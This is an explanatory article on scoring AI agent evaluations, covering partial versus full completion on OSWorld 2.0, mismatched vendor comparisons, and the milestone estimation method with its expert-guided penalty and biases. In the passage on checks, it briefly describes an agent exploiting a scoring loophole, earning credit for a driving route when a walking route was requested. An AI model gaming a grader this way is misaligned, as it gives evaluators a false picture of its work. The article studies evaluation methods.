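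The choice of score can also change the ranking. GPT-5.5 has a slightly higher partial score than Opus 4.7 but finished fewer tasks. In a separate analysis of one run per model, GPT-5.5 scored zero on 19% of tasks, against 31% for Opus 4.7, so it made at least some progress more often. With 108 tasks, the five-point gap in full completion between the two models is only about one standard error, and the gap in partial scores is smaller still, so this reversal may be due to chance. The reversal is clearer between Muse Spark 1.3 and Opus 5 at its xhigh setting, which TheAgentCompany's formula ranks in the same order as full completion does.

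Partial scores and completion rates also diverge as tasks get longer. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of tasks that take a person under 45 minutes. No model in the comparison completed any task longer than 163 minutes, although *OSWorld 2.0* reports that partial scores stayed high. An evaluator who looked only at partial scores could miss the point at which agents stop completing tasks.

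A partial score is also only as reliable as its checks. *OSWorld 2.0* describes a task that asks for the shortest walking route. If the scoring software checks only the places along the way, an agent can earn credit for a driving route. The benchmark's designers looked for such loopholes and had two people complete each task independently to check the scoring.

### Comparing unlike scores

OpenAI reports OSWorld 2.0 scores of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These are very probably partial scores, because the leaderboard gives Sol a partial score of 62.7%, close to OpenAI's figure, and a full completion rate of only 27.3%. If so, Astra scores lower than Opus 5, which has a partial score of 77.7%. Comparing Astra's 72.6% with Opus 5's full completion rate of 44.3% would make it look as if Astra finishes far more tasks.

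That doesn't show that Opus 5 is better, because the two models may not have been given the same test. Steel.dev, a company that tracks published results, warns that the June and August releases of OSWorld 2.0 differ in tasks and grading, and that OpenAI used only the tasks that work offline. *RSIAgent* reports that this subset contains 82 of the 108 tasks. According to Steel.dev, Anthropic also changed some tasks and grading for its run of Claude Fable 5.1.

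Such differences may explain why results for the same model vary so much. Steel.dev lists Muse Spark 1.3 at 32.0% full completion, while Snorkel AI lists it at 39.3%. Snorkel AI's leaderboard also has two entries for Opus 5 at maximum effort with the same tool setting, one at 44.3% and one at 31.4%. That 13-point gap is larger than the one between any two neighbouring rows in the table above.

The limit on an agent's steps also affects how many tasks it completes. GPT-5.5 completed 13.0% of tasks with a limit of either 500 or 150 steps. When Opus 4.7 could issue only one command per step, it completed 13.9% with 500 steps but only 4.6% with 150. GPT-5.5 could issue several commands per step, so the same limit allowed it to do more.

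A fair comparison needs the same type of score, the same release and set of tasks, and comparable limits. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, charts full completion for OSWorld 2.0 and includes partial scores in its downloadable data, along with each run's step limit and settings.

### Multiplying success rates from prepared states

Partial scores describe what an agent did in its actual runs. The milestone method of Phuong and colleagues instead estimates the success rate on a task that the agent may never have completed. In their study, each prepared state was a solution to the earlier stages that a person had written. The estimate for n milestones is

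P(success) ≈ P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × … × P(Mₙ | Mₙ₋₁),

where P(M₂ | M₁) is the chance of passing milestone 2 when milestone 1 is already complete. The original study used a Bayesian version of this product, which also gives an interval for the estimate.

Suppose an agent passes each of four milestones with probability 0.1, so it completes the whole task once in 10,000 attempts on average. In 400 full runs, it has a 96% chance of never succeeding. If the evaluator instead spends 100 runs on each milestone, each milestone should produce about ten successes. Multiplying the four pass rates then gives an estimate of the full-task success rate, with a standard error of about two-thirds of the true rate. This estimate is imprecise but much more informative than 400 failures.

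*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) proves that splitting a task this way doesn't increase the variance of the estimate. But repeated estimates with low variance can still all be wrong in the same direction.

### When an expert chooses the action

If an agent fails every run at a milestone, multiplying the measured success rates gives zero. In that case, Phuong and colleagues let an expert guide the agent. At each step, the agent produces several possible actions, and software sorts them from most to least probable according to the model. The expert reads down the list and picks the first action that seems likely to make progress.

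This help is a kind of rescue, so the method reduces the estimate each time. Choosing the i-th action multiplies it by

1 / (i(i + 1)).

The factor is 1/2 for the first action, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. The factors for all possible positions add up to 1, so they form a probability distribution. Phuong and colleagues justify the penalty as a measure of the information the expert supplies, which is log₂(i(i + 1)) bits, or one bit for the first action on the list.

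Højmark and colleagues object that accepting even the first action the agent proposes halves the estimate. Ten such acceptances in a row reduce it to 1/1,024, although the agent might have taken the same ten actions without help. If 80% of the agent's possible actions would make progress at each of five steps, it would complete all five unaided about 33% of the time, but the estimate would be at most 1/32, or about 3%.

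A sounder correction would depend on how likely the agent was to take the chosen action by itself. Statisticians do this in importance sampling, where they deliberately draw more of the rare cases and then weight each one by its true probability divided by its probability in the sample. Position in a list is a poor substitute for that weight, and in principle it can also make the estimate too high. If an action that the agent would take only once in 100 attempts is listed first, the factor is still 1/2.

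Højmark and colleagues found that the estimates were too low on every task they tested and had little relation to the actual success rates. The procedure may still show what an agent could do with a little help. It also works on tasks without clear milestones, although an expert has to read several possible actions at every step.

### A test of milestone estimates

Højmark and colleagues tested the milestone method on ten tasks that agents could sometimes complete. Most came from GAIA, a set of research questions that require tools, and each subtask depended on the result of the one before. The agents ran on GPT-4o or, for some easier tasks, GPT-3.5-turbo. For each task, they compared the success rate over 100 full runs with an estimate from 100 samples at each milestone.

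The result depended on what counted as success in the full runs.

| A full run succeeds if | Tasks with a true rate outside the estimate's 97.5% interval |
|---|---|
| The agent submits every intermediate result correctly and in order, and the final answer is right | 1 of 10 |
| The final answer is right | 7 of 10, with the estimate too low each time |

One miss is unsurprising, since a perfectly calibrated method would miss at least one of ten such intervals about 22% of the time, and slightly more often here because the "true" rates also come from only 100 runs. Seven misses would almost never happen by chance. The method worked only when its assumption held, even though the tasks suited it unusually well.

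Some of the extra successes under the second rule may have involved luck, as when the wrong table in the speed-limit task happens to lead to the right recommendation. Leaving out these lucky successes makes the milestone estimate too low if the evaluator wants to know how often a dangerous task gets done, but they shouldn't count towards an estimate of whether the agent can do each part of the work.

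The latest version of the paper, from October 2024, keeps the same conclusions in its abstract, and Højmark and colleagues presented it as a poster at a workshop that year. GPT-4o is far behind today's models, and no one appears to have published a repeat of the test with a current one. A stronger agent may find more ways around the listed milestones, which would push the estimates further below its true success rate. It may also follow the expected route more reliably, which would have the opposite effect. The size of the error in 2024 is therefore a weak guide to its size now.

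### Two biases that pull in opposite directions

The product of the milestone success rates counts only runs that pass every milestone, so it underestimates success when a task can be completed in other ways. If a task has three milestones, each with a success rate of 0.5, the estimate is 0.5³, or 12.5%. If 10% of the runs that miss a milestone still reach the right result in another way, the true rate is 0.125 + 0.875 × 0.1, or about 21%. Højmark and colleagues give crosswords as a simple example of a task with many routes, since people can fill in the words in many orders. Someone repairing a large program can also choose which fault to fix first. As tasks become more complex, it gets harder to list milestones that every successful run must pass.

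Prepared states can make the estimate of end-to-end success too high. Suppose an agent passes each of four steps with probability 0.8 when it starts from a clean, correct solution to the earlier ones. The estimated end-to-end rate is 0.8⁴, or 0.41. In a full run, however, the last three steps start from the agent's own work. If that work is disorganised or contains errors that the milestone checks missed, the agent's success rate on those steps might fall to 0.5. The true end-to-end rate would then be 0.8 × 0.5³, or 0.10, about a quarter of the estimate.

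This gap grows with the number of steps. With ten steps and the same probabilities, the prepared-state estimate would be 11% and the true rate about 0.16%, nearly 70 times lower. The 0.5 is invented, but the low scores of coding agents that had to build on their own code suggest that such a drop is plausible.

We can learn little about this second bias from the calibration test, because Højmark and colleagues usually started later milestones from states in the agent's own runs that had passed the previous milestone, rather than from a person's solution. Those states keep any mess the agent left behind, so using them is a good way to reduce the bias. The original method, which uses a person's solution, might have produced higher estimates on the same ten tasks.

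When few runs pass a milestone, the evaluator has few of the agent's own states from which to start runs at the next one. If only five of 100 runs pass the first milestone, every run at the second must start from one of those five states. Those runs form only five clusters, and a confidence interval that ignores the clustering will be too narrow. If no run passes, the evaluator must use prepared states. The bias from prepared states is therefore hardest to avoid when success is rare, which is when evaluators most need the method.

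The two biases can also cancel out. In the four-step example, the listed route succeeds 10% of the time. If about a third of the remaining runs finish by another route, the overall success rate is close to 41%, the same as the estimate. An evaluator who checked only the totals would think the method was accurate, but the agreement could disappear on a task with fewer alternative routes. Evaluators would detect both errors if they tested each milestone from both prepared states and states the agent had reached itself, and recorded the route each successful full run took.

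### Which score to use

To diagnose a weakness, an evaluator needs the separate checkpoint results and the logs to explain them. A missed checkpoint may mean that the agent tried and failed, or that an earlier error kept it from trying. *OSWorld 2.0* labels particular kinds of difficulty, such as a message that arrives mid-task, as "handled", "blocked" if the difficulty stopped the agent, or "untested" if the agent never reached it or took a shortcut. Only a "blocked" label is evidence of weakness at that kind of difficulty. For an untested step, the evaluator can start the agent there from a prepared state and report the result separately, without multiplying it by other scores.

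Logs can also show that a low score is due to flaws in the test. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, examined the airline tasks in an earlier version of τ²-bench. They found that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had led the benchmark to understate by nearly 50% how often leading agents could succeed in all five attempts. They also point out that a coding agent that makes a small syntax error gets the same pass-or-fail score as one that deletes a whole branch of the code. Most checkpoint totals would not distinguish those failures well either, unless a checkpoint tests for the damage.

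Full completion is the better main score for ranking agents that have to deliver finished work. A customer who wants an expense claim filed gains little from an agent that collects the receipts but submits the wrong amount. Partial scores become useful when nearly every agent fails, as on OSWorld 2.0's longest tasks, which no agent fully completed. They may also suit users who plan to finish the job themselves, if the points reflect how much work the agent saves. Publishing both scores for every run lets readers see when the ranking depends on which score is used.

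For rare successes, a milestone estimate is often the only practical option, but the report should state which routes it covers and where its starting states came from. Leaving out alternative routes understates the risk that an agent could do something dangerous, so it is the more serious error when that risk is the concern. For a company that wants to promise its agent rarely fails, it is more serious to estimate from states cleaner than the agent will have. The formal bounds of Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues don't avoid these problems, because they assume a single route and the paper doesn't test whether success rates measured from prepared states hold in real use.

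Højmark and colleagues suggest borrowing methods that engineers and physicists use to study rare events. In one method, weighted ensemble sampling, researchers run many copies of a process, duplicate those that get closer to the event and drop some of the others, adjusting each copy's weight so that the total probability stays correct. Evaluators could do this with saved states. Every copy would continue from the agent's own work, and a final check of the outcome could count successes by any route. Evaluators would still need a reliable way to tell which runs were getting closer to success, because a poor measure of progress could leave them with very few copies on the routes that succeed.
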